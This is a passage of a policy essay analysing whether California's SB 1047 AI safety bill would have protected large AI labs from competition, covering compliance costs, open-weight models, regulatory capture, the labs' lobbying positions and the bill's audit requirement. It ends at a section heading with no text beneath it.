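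The Foundation for American Innovation's *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes Too Far*, which opposed the Senate-passed version of the bill, conceded that training covered models cost hundreds of millions of dollars and concluded that the computing threshold was "not likely to burden smaller AI companies or startups anytime soon". Denton ignored this in claiming that the reporting rules would overwhelm "developers with meager resources". If anything, developers below the threshold would have had a small cost advantage over the labs. The fixed costs of compliance could have helped the largest labs only against other companies rich enough to train covered models, such as xAI or a new company with similar ambitions.

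### The jump at the threshold

All of SB 1047's duties would have applied once a developer spent more than $100 million on computing power for a model with more than 10^26 operations, and none would have applied to a developer that spent less. If compliance cost $5 million, a company raising its budget from $98 million to $103 million would have paid $10 million for $5 million of additional computing power, so some companies would have kept their spending just below the threshold.

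Engine feared a larger effect, that potential developers would turn to other kinds of AI work or leave California. The jump in compliance cost looks too small to cause that by itself. The cost is nearly 5 percent of a $103 million training budget and 2.5 percent of a $200 million one. A company that expects to reach the frontier would move past the threshold quickly. The jump would have mattered most to a company that wanted to stay just above the threshold for years, which seems an unlikely goal in an industry where training costs more than double annually.

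In its letter, Engine also objected to the uncertainty of judging a model's safety before training, calling such judgements guesswork. Investors may well dislike uncertainty more than known legal costs. The enrolled text reduced this uncertainty by leaving the assessment of the model itself until just before its first use or release.

The large labs would also have had a head start. They had already promised, at the White House and at a summit in Seoul, to do much of the testing that the bill required, so they had teams and procedures that a newcomer would have had to build. This explains how compliance could favour the leaders more believably than Midha's argument about lawyers does. But the bill also required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions only for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, so a newcomer could have copied a good deal from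 them for free.

Lofgren and Eshoo suggested that legislators look for "pathways for small firms to safely comply" with the same requirements as large ones. The bill offered no such pathway. It could have phased in the audit for a company's first covered model, or funded state testing staff to help new developers, with little loss of safety.

The bill's supporters could point to CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, as help for smaller players. Critics mostly liked the idea. Engine thought public computing power would benefit startups but preferred a separate bill, and Lofgren and Eshoo backed it while noting that the source of the money was unclear. But the bill did not commit the state to building anything. A 14-member consortium would have written a plan by January 2026, including a cost estimate, and only if the legislature funded the work. If the state had then built a large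 cluster, it could have helped competition far more than $5 million in compliance costs would have hurt it.

### What would have happened to open models

A developer can sell access to a model over the internet or publish its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download published weights and modify the model. In an August 7 letter to Wiener, posted by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren wrote that smaller companies have advanced models because bigger companies release them, and that few could afford to develop their own. She expected the bill to reduce such releases by holding the original developer liable when somebody else misused the model.

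Her argument works because the same duty is harder for an open developer to meet. A company that sells access to its model can watch for misuse, cut off customers and fix weaknesses, but a company that publishes the weights can do none of this for downloaded copies. The duty of care in the enrolled bill would still have covered modified copies, so some developers would have kept their best models closed. Startups would then have had to rent those models from companies that could raise the price, change the terms or launch a competing product.

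Engine said this would matter so much to startups because open models save them the most expensive part of development. In *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, Brooks (2024) said that the bill might unintentionally suppress the release of open models and cripple the small businesses and researchers that rely on them. He was head of public policy at Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, so he had an interest in the matter. Denton pointed to OpenAI's history. After the company released parts of GPT-2, an early language model, outsiders used it to build a patent-claim generator and a text adventure game. OpenAI later closed its models and partnered with Microsoft.

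The critics' claims about shutdown were weaker. The Foundation for American Innovation said a developer could comply with the shutdown rule only by keeping its model closed, because the Senate version seemed to cover copies on other people's computers. The Assembly fixed this by limiting the duty to models the developer controls, but Lofgren still wrote in August that "kill switches" would decimate the businesses built around AI models. By then the rule no longer endangered startups running their own downloaded copies. It was still a danger to startups renting access to a closed model, but the owner of a closed model can switch it off without any law.

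SB 1047 would have given the state a much clearer basis for holding developers responsible for crimes that strangers committed with their models. Developers were already liable for harm under ordinary negligence law, and the bill said its duties added to existing ones, but courts are often reluctant to blame the maker of a general-purpose tool for a stranger's crime. The Foundation for American Innovation cited the case of MafiaBoy, a 15-year-old who took down the websites of Yahoo, eBay and Amazon in 2000 and caused damage estimated at between $7.5 million and $1.2 billion. It thought prosecuting Microsoft because he used a personal computer would have been ludicrous. The bill would also have let the Attorney General go to court before anyone was hurt.

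The likely loss to startups depends on how good the remaining open models would have been. The bill did not cover models trained for less than $100 million, and those would have kept improving as computing power got cheaper. Models already published would have stayed available. Lofgren and Eshoo themselves argued that the bill was useless against terrorists because a developer could publish a model in another state and Californians would then download it. If they were right, startups could have downloaded it too, and the bill would have done much less to entrench the closed labs. Lofgren and Eshoo probably exaggerated, because the bill's duties did not depend on where a company was based, and only a developer with no business in California could have safely ignored it.

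Lofgren cited the example of Meta, which had recently decided not to release an advanced multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text) in Europe because of the rules there. Companies do sometimes withhold models from places with unwelcome laws, but Meta's case makes it hard to call the bill's effect protection for large labs. Meta was one of the world's biggest AI developers and the leading American publisher of open models, so a rule that discouraged open release would have hurt it. The gains would have gone to the labs that sell access to closed models.

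After the August amendments, policy analyst Dean Ball still called the bill "a kind of purgatory for open models" in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*. He meant future frontier models, and the claim is reasonable for those. Of the four effects, this one was the most likely to hurt startups that the bill did not cover, though nobody can say by how much.

### Evidence from Europe's data protection law

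The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, provides some evidence that a well-meant rule can concentrate a market. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after enforcement began in May 2018. Within a week, the websites cut their use of these suppliers for EU residents by 15 percent. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and the relative concentration of the market rose by 17 percent. Suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained share.

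The overall effect was gone by the end of 2018. It lasted among advertising suppliers, the group that regulators examined most closely.

The study is weak evidence about SB 1047's compliance costs. The European law applied to suppliers of all sizes, whereas SB 1047 did not cover small developers. Data protection laws also generally cover many ordinary businesses. The official assessment that Rinehart discusses counted 52,326 under California's privacy law, compared with at most 15 under the federal AI reporting rule. SB 1047 would also have given customers no legal reason to avoid small AI suppliers.

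The European case is more useful for showing how companies react when they can be held liable for what others do. European websites could get into trouble over what their suppliers did with personal data, which gave them a reason to keep suppliers with large legal departments and drop the rest. SB 1047 would have made the developer of a large model partly responsible for what others did with modified copies. A cautious developer might have responded similarly, giving access to established companies it could check and refusing small ones it could not. If the European pattern held, many developers would have become less cautious about renting out access after a few months, once they saw how the Attorney General enforced the law. They would probably have stayed cautious about publishing weights for longer, because publication cannot be undone.

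### Who would have shaped the rules

Midha expected large companies, with their "armies of lawyers and lobbyists", to shape the bill's definitions to their advantage. One of the supporters' main defences of the bill was that only a few major firms would have to comply. Congresswomen Lofgren and Eshoo replied that those few firms would then have the means to influence the regulator and protect their power. This is a good point, because a handful of companies with billions at stake can organise easily, while startups that hope to become covered developers in five years will not send anyone to the hearings.

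Ball took a different view in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay about the June version of the bill. He thought the regulator would be captured over ten or twenty years, but mainly by teachers, doctors, lawyers and other groups whose work AI might replace.

He imagined an office set up to prevent AI catastrophes that never come. Its staff have little to do and want to justify their budget. Parents start using AI to teach their children at home, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions press the legislature to act. The office cannot regulate education, but it does regulate the models the parents use. So it re-examines the developers' safety filings, finds them inadequate and perhaps sues. The legislature rewards it with more staff and wider powers. The office could also have lowered the computing threshold for fine-tuning until it covered companies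 that make educational software.

Ball's argument is closer to Stigler's account of regulation than most of the critics' arguments, since the railroads in that account also used the state against a new technology. But in Ball's version, the large AI labs are the victims, along with their customers. He told readers on Hyperdimensional that capture by AI companies was "quite likely" too, because their fees would pay the office's staff, and that he had left this out because others had covered it well. The Foundation for American Innovation had also criticised the fees, arguing that an agency funded by the industry it regulates is less accountable and easier to capture.

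The August amendments removed the office and its fees, which settled this objection. Ball's larger worry remained, since he still expected political pressure on whoever replaced the office. The newsletter From the New World said that the office had been "eliminated in name only". Its earlier article, *Block SB 1047*, had warned that people who wanted to stop AI research would control the regulator, a third prediction about who would capture it. The predictions cannot all be right, but they all arise because the state would have had to write rules about something that few people understood, with no settled standards.

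Under the enrolled bill, the Government Operations Agency would have reset the computing thresholds, issued binding audit rules after hearing from industry, and published guidance on what the developers' duties involved in practice. Developers would also have had to consider "industry best practices" along with federal guidance. Lofgren complained in August that the standards underlying these requirements did not exist yet. If so, the leading labs' practices would have served as the standards.

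The law professor Lawrence Lessig defended this approach in The Nation (2024), dismissing talk of corporate capture. He wrote that good regulation makes companies adopt safe procedures without officials specifying the technical details. An agency that writes fewer technical rules does give lobbyists less to influence. The bill also limited how much the leading labs' practices would count in court. It compared a developer only with developers of "comparably powerful models", so a newcomer with a $100 million model would not automatically have had to match a lab with a $1 billion one.

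### The Board of Frontier Models

The nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had a veto over the agency's regulations and guidance. The Governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, critical infrastructure cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics with expertise in AI. The Senate Rules Committee would have chosen the last two, and the bill set no qualifications for them.

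The bill barred board members from having financial interests in entities the board regulated, taking instructions from anyone, or doing work incompatible with the position. These rules would have kept a serving OpenAI executive or a large Google shareholder off the board, blocking the most direct route to capture. The ban on financial interests might even have been too strict, because the bill did not define "financial interest" and a very literal reading could have excluded anyone whose pension fund held shares in Microsoft.

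But the ban covered only the time a member was on the board. Someone could have left a lab, sold their shares, joined the board the next month, and gone back to the lab after their term. The bill had no waiting period before or after a member's term, so a member who hoped for a job at a lab later would have had a reason to favor that lab. It was also unclear whether the ban covered an academic whose university laboratory depended on a grant from an AI company.

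A large lab could also have sought a friendlier board without bribing or hiring anyone on it, by lobbying the Governor, who would have appointed a majority of the members. Members would have served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, so although they were forbidden to take instructions, they could still have lost their seats for how they voted. The bill's own ban on financial interests did not apply to the agency's staff, who would have drafted the rules, although California's general conflict-of-interest laws would have covered them.

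The labs could have gained fairly little by capturing the agency. They could have pressed for a higher computing threshold, which would have freed some of them from the bill without harming startups. They could also have pressed for very detailed guidance on testing and security that suited their own procedures, which a new rival would have found expensive to follow. Because the agency had no power over the $100 million floor, a lab that captured the agency could have made things harder for a new competitor like xAI, but not for the companies in Y Combinator's letter.

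## Did the large AI labs want the bill?

Some critics said that the large AI labs were behind SB 1047, a stronger charge than that the bill would protect them. According to *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator presented the bill as a ploy by the market leaders to create a regulatory moat. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists opponents of the bill, one of whom called it "a play for regulatory capture".

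It is very unlikely that the large AI labs wanted the bill. Most of them opposed it, and none publicly supported it until the last two weeks of August, after it had passed the Senate and every Assembly committee.

### Why people believed it

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create a new agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and revoke licences when necessary. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits. He said that new rules should not slow down smaller companies or open-source projects, but a licence is the kind of barrier to entry that Stigler expected an industry to ask for.

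SB 1047 resembled parts of Altman's plan. It included a size threshold, safety protocols, audits and, until August 2024, a new state office. But developers would not have needed a licence to train or release a model, so the state could not have turned newcomers away as the Civil Aeronautics Board did with airlines.

The labs' voluntary promises added to the suspicion. They had made commitments at the White House in July 2023 and at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. Wiener told the investors that his bill would write such commitments into law, so a skeptic could conclude that the labs had little to lose from it.

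But the companies used their promises as an argument against the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), which urged Assembly members to vote no, pointed out that many of the Chamber's members had signed the White House commitments. A company can revise or break a voluntary commitment without being sued by the Attorney General. The labs probably preferred the commitments to the bill for that reason, so their promises are poor evidence that they wanted it.

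### The trade associations

Trade groups representing the AI industry's largest companies opposed SB 1047 from the time Wiener introduced it in February 2024, while parts of the startup world became increasingly vocal only in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024). On March 11 the Chamber of Progress (2024), a tech industry association, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would "limit competition and slow innovation". Later that month a coalition led by CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby, told the same committee that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety.

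The August amendments did not win these groups over. On August 23 the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies still strongly opposed the bill and said no amount of clarification could fix it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom to veto it. So did a coalition that included NetChoice, TechFreedom and the startup lobby Engine, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024).

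Membership of a trade group is weak evidence of what a company thinks, as Transformer noted. Lovely (2024) reported in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, for The Nation, that TechNet, which opposed the bill, had OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta as members. Anthropic ended up disagreeing with TechNet. However, Korte and Gardiner (2024) wrote in *Big Tech and the little guy* that companies like Meta and Google had followed the bill closely for months and had mostly let TechNet and the Chamber of Progress speak for them.

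### Meta, Google and Microsoft

Meta began speaking for itself on June 25, when Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer for policy, sent a letter to Wiener and other officials. The company had not previously spoken out about state-level AI regulation. Sherman wrote that the bill "fundamentally misunderstands" AI and would make developers liable for things they could not prevent. He expected this to discourage companies from releasing open models, which could leave the market with only a handful of models and hurt startups. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, he also complained that no benchmarks existed for the safety testing the bill required.

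Meta, which published open models and expected the bill to hurt it, was therefore making the capture argument itself. Its opposition is good evidence that it did not seek the bill, but very little evidence of whether the labs that sold access to closed models did.

Google's head of AI and emerging tech policy, Alice Friend, also wrote to Assembly members and the Newsom administration in June, saying the bill would inadvertently undercut innovation without doing much about known risks. A staff analysis for the Assembly Judiciary Committee listed Google as opposed unless amended, Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as fully opposed. "Opposed unless amended" is partly a bargaining position. Friend wrote two months before the August amendments, so her letter does not establish Google's view of the final text.

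Microsoft's position is the least clear of the large companies'. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral but would prefer a national law. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) grouped Microsoft with Meta and Google as tech giants that had opposed the bill and sent lawmakers lengthy letters. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft asked for large changes without formally opposing the bill, but neither suggests that it wanted the bill to pass.

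### OpenAI

OpenAI took no public position on SB 1047 until mid-August, when a spokeswoman criticised it in the New York Times. On August 21 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill. OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are matters of national security and because a patchwork of state laws would weaken America's technological lead. Kwon also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California.

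Kwon was writing about the amended bill, since he mentioned the Board of Frontier Models within the Government Operations Agency. Wiener had by then removed the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division, but OpenAI still opposed the bill. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quoted Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This is nearly right, since Kwon brought up the safety protocols and the Attorney General's powers only to argue that federal agencies should handle such things.

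OpenAI's position was formally consistent with Altman's testimony, because he had asked Congress, not California, for a licensing agency. But Kwon named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported, and none would have required AI developers to get licenses. By his description, one would have backed the federal AI Safety Institute, another would have widened access to AI research resources, and the third would have promoted AI education. So in August 2024 OpenAI was opposing binding state regulation while endorsing federal bills that would have required much less of it than Altman had proposed.

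Lovely thought the labs' leaders had called for regulation only until someone tried to regulate them. The investors had concluded from the same calls that the labs did want regulation, because it would keep competitors out. Lovely's explanation fits OpenAI's conduct better. Or OpenAI may have wanted strict federal rules, perhaps ones it could shape, and thought a California law would get in the way. That might be a reason to suspect a later federal bill, but it does not connect OpenAI to SB 1047.

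Some former OpenAI employees openly disagreed with the company. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), sent to Newsom and the legislature's leaders two days after Kwon's letter, they warned that companies racing to build artificial general intelligence might create systems that pose a risk of critical harms.

### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic came closer to supporting the bill than any other large lab except xAI, and it had more visible influence on the text. On July 23 its state and local policy lead, Hank Dempsey, wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. He told her that Anthropic did not support the bill in its current form and would commit to supporting it only if legislators made all its proposed changes (Anthropic, 2024).

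Dempsey objected mainly to what he called "pre-harm enforcement". Under the version he was discussing, the state could sue a developer for large penalties because its safety protocol was inadequate, even if no harm had occurred. He thought officials might be wrong about which precautions worked, since the field was so new. He proposed that each company write and publish its own protocol. Before any harm occurred, the state could then sue only if a company had failed to adopt, publish or follow a protocol, had made materially false statements about it, or was creating an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a protocol that fell short of best practice materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

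Anthropic's letter disappointed many people who worked on AI safety. A researcher at a top company told Lovely that safety colleagues there seemed to support the bill and were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". Wiener told Lovely he liked most of Anthropic's proposals but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred.

On August 21, after the August 15 amendments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom about the bill. He placed the new text about halfway between Anthropic's own version and the original bill, and judged that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, although people often describe the letter as an endorsement. He said that compliance was probably feasible "for companies like ours" and listed several remaining worries, including that the Attorney General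 could still seek a court order before any harm had occurred.

The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the enrolled bill.

| Anthropic's request in July | In the enrolled bill? | Who stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but the Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers | Every covered developer, and any company the Division might have covered later |
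| Remove the perjury penalty | Yes | Every covered developer |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the state | Yes, though the Attorney General could ask for the full version | Every covered developer |
| Count the quality of a developer's protocol in judging reasonable care | Yes | Mostly developers that already had a good protocol |
| Cover fine-tuning only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly: the $10 million floor, combined with a threshold in operations | Companies that adapt other companies' models |
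| Let the state raise the computing threshold but not lower it | Partly: the agency could do either | Companies just below the threshold |
| Restrict enforcement before harm | Partly: narrower penalties, but court orders remained | Every covered developer |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | No, the limit stayed at 72 hours | Every covered developer |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | No | Every covered developer |
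| Drop the catch-all category of critical harm | No | Every covered developer |
| Drop customer checks by operators of computing clusters | No | Cloud companies |

Most of Anthropic's successful requests were popular and would have helped every covered developer about equally. Startup founders and investors had attacked the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause for months, so Wiener would have had good reasons to remove both even if Anthropic had never written to the legislature.

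The clause about the quality of protocols slightly favored labs that had already written good ones. Anthropic had been the first company to adopt such a policy, and Dempsey wrote that its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting and refining it. A rival starting from nothing would have had to make a similar effort. Amodei openly wanted this, writing that it was important to "systematize and incentivize this attitude across the industry". Requiring competitors to do work that a company already does is a classic way for that company to gain from regulation, even if it sincerely thinks they should do the work.

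The advantage would have been small, however, because OpenAI and Google already had similar policies and Anthropic wanted each company to choose what its protocol contained. It would also have been mainly over other large developers. The startup Magic had a policy too, which suggests that a smaller company could write one.

Anthropic's fine-tuning proposal would have been more generous to startups than the enrolled bill was. Suppose a large lab spends $1 billion training a model and a startup spends $50 million fine-tuning it. Anthropic's rule would have exempted the startup because it spent less than 10 percent of the original training cost, or $100 million. Under the enrolled bill, the startup would have become a covered developer if its run used at least 3×10^25 operations. Anthropic would also have removed the state's power to lower the thresholds, which was the part of the investors'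 complaint about coverage that was still justified after August.

Two of Anthropic's requests are easier to criticise. One would have deleted a section requiring uniform prices for computing power and AI models. Dempsey said the section had nothing to do with preventing catastrophes and might have unintended effects on the market. That may be true, but a uniform-price rule can stop a cloud company from giving a favoured AI lab better terms than a startup gets, and Anthropic was a good candidate for better terms. Reuters' *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs* noted that Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, backed Anthropic, and both sold cloud computing. Amodei's August letter does not list the pricing section as either a success or a failure.

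The other proposed change would have removed cloud companies' duty to check on customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Dempsey argued that the duty duplicated federal requirements. Dropping it would have spared Amazon and Google some work, but it stayed in the bill.

Anthropic also won no concessions on whistleblowers or audits. LAist reported that legislators expanded the whistleblower protections after the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recommended it in June. They kept the broader protections when Anthropic asked a month later to narrow them. The audit requirement became stricter over the summer, as the committee had proposed in June that audits begin in 2028 and the enrolled bill set the start date at 2026. Amodei was uneasy that the state could issue binding rules for auditors and that auditors would have to decide whether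 a developer had taken "reasonable care".

Anthropic mostly used its influence to make the bill less burdensome for everyone. A company trying to shut out competitors would have wanted rules that were hard for others to follow, and would have been unlikely to refuse to support the bill in July. Critics can still fairly object to a company having so much say over a law that would regulate it.

### Musk and the labs' employees

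Elon Musk, who runs xAI, gave the clearest endorsement from the head of an AI lab, posting on August 26 that it was a tough call but California should probably pass the bill. The blog Astral Codex Ten, drawing on anonymous supporters of SB 1047, guessed that Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, deserved much of the credit.

Musk had been calling for AI regulation for years, and he was suing OpenAI at the time, so he may have enjoyed supporting a law that his rival opposed. But the moat charge fits him poorly. xAI was little more than a year old and was trying to catch up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so it would have been among the first to suffer if SB 1047 had made it harder for new companies to reach the frontier. Musk may have expected xAI to get past that barrier and later rivals to be held back by it, but he had little reason to worry about them when the leaders were so far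 ahead.

On September 9 at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter to Newsom in support of the bill. Financial gain is an unlikely motive for the signatories from OpenAI and Meta. Lab employees often own shares in their employers, but managers at those two companies also owned shares and had decided that the bill was bad for business. The signatories probably supported the bill because they worried about the risks of AI. They were a small fraction of the five companies' workforces and did not speak for the companies.

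### What the labs' opposition proves

Economists often infer what people want from what they do, a method called revealed preference. If OpenAI had expected SB 1047 to make it richer by holding back its competitors, it would probably have supported the bill or at least kept quiet. Instead it opposed the bill, as did Meta and Google.

The labs are very unlikely to have secretly supported the bill. Newsom had been warning publicly since May about over-regulating AI, so a company that wanted the bill would have taken a serious risk by publicly opposing it and giving him reasons to veto it. None of the bill's three sponsors was an AI company, and Astral Codex Ten traced the bill partly to Wiener's conversations with people worried about AI risk. The labs' opposition therefore comes close to refuting the charge that they sought the bill.

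A large lab's opposition to SB 1047 does not show that the bill would have been harmless to smaller companies. Suppose the lab expects the bill to cost it $40 million a year in compliance and legal risk, but to bring in an extra $15 million a year by slowing down a smaller rival. The lab would be $25 million a year worse off, so it would lobby against the bill, and the bill would still damage competition.

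The labs' behaviour puts a rough limit on how much they expected to gain from the bill. Meta's opposition doesn't help set that limit, because Meta expected to lose from any rule that discouraged open models. OpenAI's opposition is much better evidence, since the company sold access to closed models and had more to gain than almost anyone if open ones disappeared. It must have thought this gain was worth less than the cost of the law. If compliance was as manageable as Amodei said, the expected gain was probably small, unless OpenAI was very afraid of being sued.

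That inference would be weaker if OpenAI cared mostly about the precedent. Both OpenAI and the trade associations complained about fragmented regulation, and a company that fears many more state laws may oppose the first one even if that law would slightly raise its profits. Fear of precedent probably mattered a good deal, since Kwon said little about the bill's provisions.

Support for the bill is no better a guide to its effects than opposition. Anthropic's qualified approval and Musk's endorsement do not prove that either expected to profit, since someone who believes AI could cause a catastrophe might accept costly rules to prevent one. A critic who treats Anthropic's letter as proof of capture should also treat OpenAI's letter opposing the bill as proof against capture.

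Astral Codex Ten complained that the bill's opponents never admitted their mistake about the labs, or even stopped calling the bill a plot by big AI companies. The blog gave no examples, and some opponents' arguments had never depended on a plot. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, told Bloomberg Law in June only that the bill "might protect the Big Tech". Lofgren and Eshoo argued on August 19, after Meta and Google had objected to the bill, that the few covered companies could end up influencing their regulator. That argument did not depend on what the companies wanted. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, repeated its objections while Newsom was considering a veto. It expected the bill to limit startups' access to advanced models and make them more dependent on proprietary systems, which could have happened whether or not OpenAI wanted it.

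The labs' opposition to the bill also did not disprove Andreessen's accusation against people who earn a living by warning about AI. He could concede that OpenAI had fought the bill and still say that safety advocates and their organisations stood to gain from it.

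## Would the bill have created a market for audits and safety testing?

SB 1047 would have created a market for audits by requiring every covered developer to hire an outside auditor each year. That requirement came from an Assembly committee. The market would have been small, perhaps $3 million to $30 million a year. The bill did not require developers to buy safety tests.

Pirate Wires, an online technology publication, made the best-known version of the accusation in the summer of 2024, in an article about Hendrycks and Gray Swan, whose products test AI models for weaknesses and protect them from attack. Andreessen had made the general accusation a year earlier, when he counted paid AI safety experts among his bootleggers. A company can charge more when the law requires customers to buy what it sells, and more still when the state limits who may sell it. People who own such a company and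 help write the requirement would therefore be creating customers for themselves.

The trade associations that fought California's later auditing bills had a different complaint. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", according to *SB 813*, a July 2026 staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That complaint is compatible with the charge, because if a law creates customers before there are many sellers, the few existing sellers can raise their prices.

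### What the audit clause required

Under the bill's final text, the audits would have started on January 1, 2026, and covered the section containing nearly all of a developer's duties. The auditor would have had access to unredacted documents when the work required them.

The auditor would have written a report assessing in detail what the developer had done to comply, listing any violations and recommending improvements. The report, signed by the lead auditor, would also have assessed the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance had real power. The developer would have had to disclose the report on the same terms as its safety protocol and keep a full copy for as long as the model was available plus five years.

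The first year's audits would have taken place without binding state rules on auditors' integrity and independence, because the Government Operations Agency had until January 1, 2027, to issue them. The bill itself required only an "independent audit" in line with best practices. No clause clearly barred a startup from testing a lab's model in March 2026 and then checking its own work by auditing the lab in October, though a court might well have said that such an audit was not independent. By contrast, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the federal accounting law of 2002, bars accountants from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

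The penalties for auditors were fairly light and poorly drafted. An auditor who broke the rules deliberately or recklessly would apparently have faced a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one, and $10 million in total for related violations. But the bill tied the $50,000 figure to the section on computing clusters, so the Attorney General could have argued that only the $10 million limit applied to auditors.

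The bill also set a stricter standard, with no need to prove intent or recklessness, for an auditor who violated paragraph (6). But paragraph (6) covers the developer's duty to publish the report, while the ban on misrepresentations by auditors is in paragraph (7). Citing the wrong paragraph would have made little difference in practice, because an auditor could break the ban only by knowingly misrepresenting something, and the rule on deliberate violations already covered that.

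A $50,000 penalty would have been a minor cost for an auditor charging $1 million, and displeasing the client could have cost much more. The developer would have chosen the auditor, paid it, and decided whether to hire it again. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

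### Audits and safety tests

An audit under SB 1047 would have checked whether a developer had followed the rules, while a safety test measures what a model can do. For example, a lab's protocol might require ten biologists to each spend 20 hours trying to get a new model to help them make a weapon. The testers would recruit the biologists and report the model's answers. Some months later, the auditor would check that ten biologists took part, that the lab kept the records, and that someone with authority read the results before the lab released the model.

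An accounting or consulting firm, or a company that specialises in auditing AI, could do most of the auditor's job in this example. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of a later bill, named three such specialist companies, Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and Babl. Testing for catastrophic risks takes people who know about weapons, hacking and the ways models fail. METR, Gray Swan and the labs have such people.

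Auditing and safety testing would have overlapped. The auditor would have had to judge compliance with duties such as taking "reasonable care" over testing, and an accountant can't tell whether a biology test was any good. An accounting firm would probably have hired experts, perhaps from a testing firm, or a testing firm might have sold audits itself. This is the most direct way the audit clause could have brought business to a company like Gray Swan.

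The enrolled bill would have let developers do all of their testing with their own staff, but it would also have given them two legal reasons to hire outsiders. First, a developer's yearly statement to the Attorney General had to describe the testing it was based on and give contact details for any third parties the developer had relied on. Second, in a lawsuit, the court would have considered the "quality and rigor" of the developer's investigation and evaluation of risks when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. A test by a respected outsider would have looked better in court than one by employees whose bonuses depended on the release.

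The bill might therefore have increased demand for outside testing somewhat, but that demand already existed. According to the committee's 2025 analysis, many AI companies "openly flaunt" their use of independent evaluation, and OpenAI set up a network of outside testers in 2023.

### Where the audit clause came from

The version of SB 1047 that reached the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in June 2024 required developers to conduct audits "including through third parties as appropriate" and required the Frontier Model Division to set up an optional scheme for accrediting auditors. The committee's amendments made outside audits mandatory.

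| | Bill as of June 5, 2024 | Committee's amendments, June 18 | Enrolled bill, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Where appropriate | Required from 2028 | Required from 2026 |
| What the auditor supplied | Not specified | Certificate of compliance, which the developer needed before using or releasing a model | Yearly report |
| Who could be an auditor | Anyone, with optional accreditation | Only auditors accredited by the state | Anyone independent, subject to state rules due by 2027 |
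| Outside experts in safety tests | Protocol had to cover modifications by "third-party experts" | Phrase removed | Phrase absent |

This history largely refutes the claim that the sponsors wrote a market for auditors into the bill. They had backed it for four months while it contained no compulsory audit. They could have privately suggested one to the committee, but its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, is a more likely source. She went on to write AB 1405 and two other bills that involved auditing AI. When Newsom signed AB 1405, she said that industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

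The June 5 text better supports the charge that the bill favoured testing firms. It required a developer to explain how its testing took account of modifications "performed by third-party experts" trying to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. Read literally, this would have pushed every covered developer to bring in outside experts. There was also a good public reason for the requirement, since employees may not try very hard to show that their own company's model is dangerous. The committee deleted the phrase, and it was not in the bill that Newsom vetoed.

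The committee's version would have been the most lucrative for auditors. A lab with a finished model that cost over $100 million loses money every week it waits for a certificate, so it would pay a lot for a quick one. Accreditation would have limited the number of firms that could issue it. The enrolled bill had no certificate or accreditation, but it moved the first audits two years earlier. The wording does not show who asked for the earlier date, so the charge could still have some merit.

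### How large the market would have been

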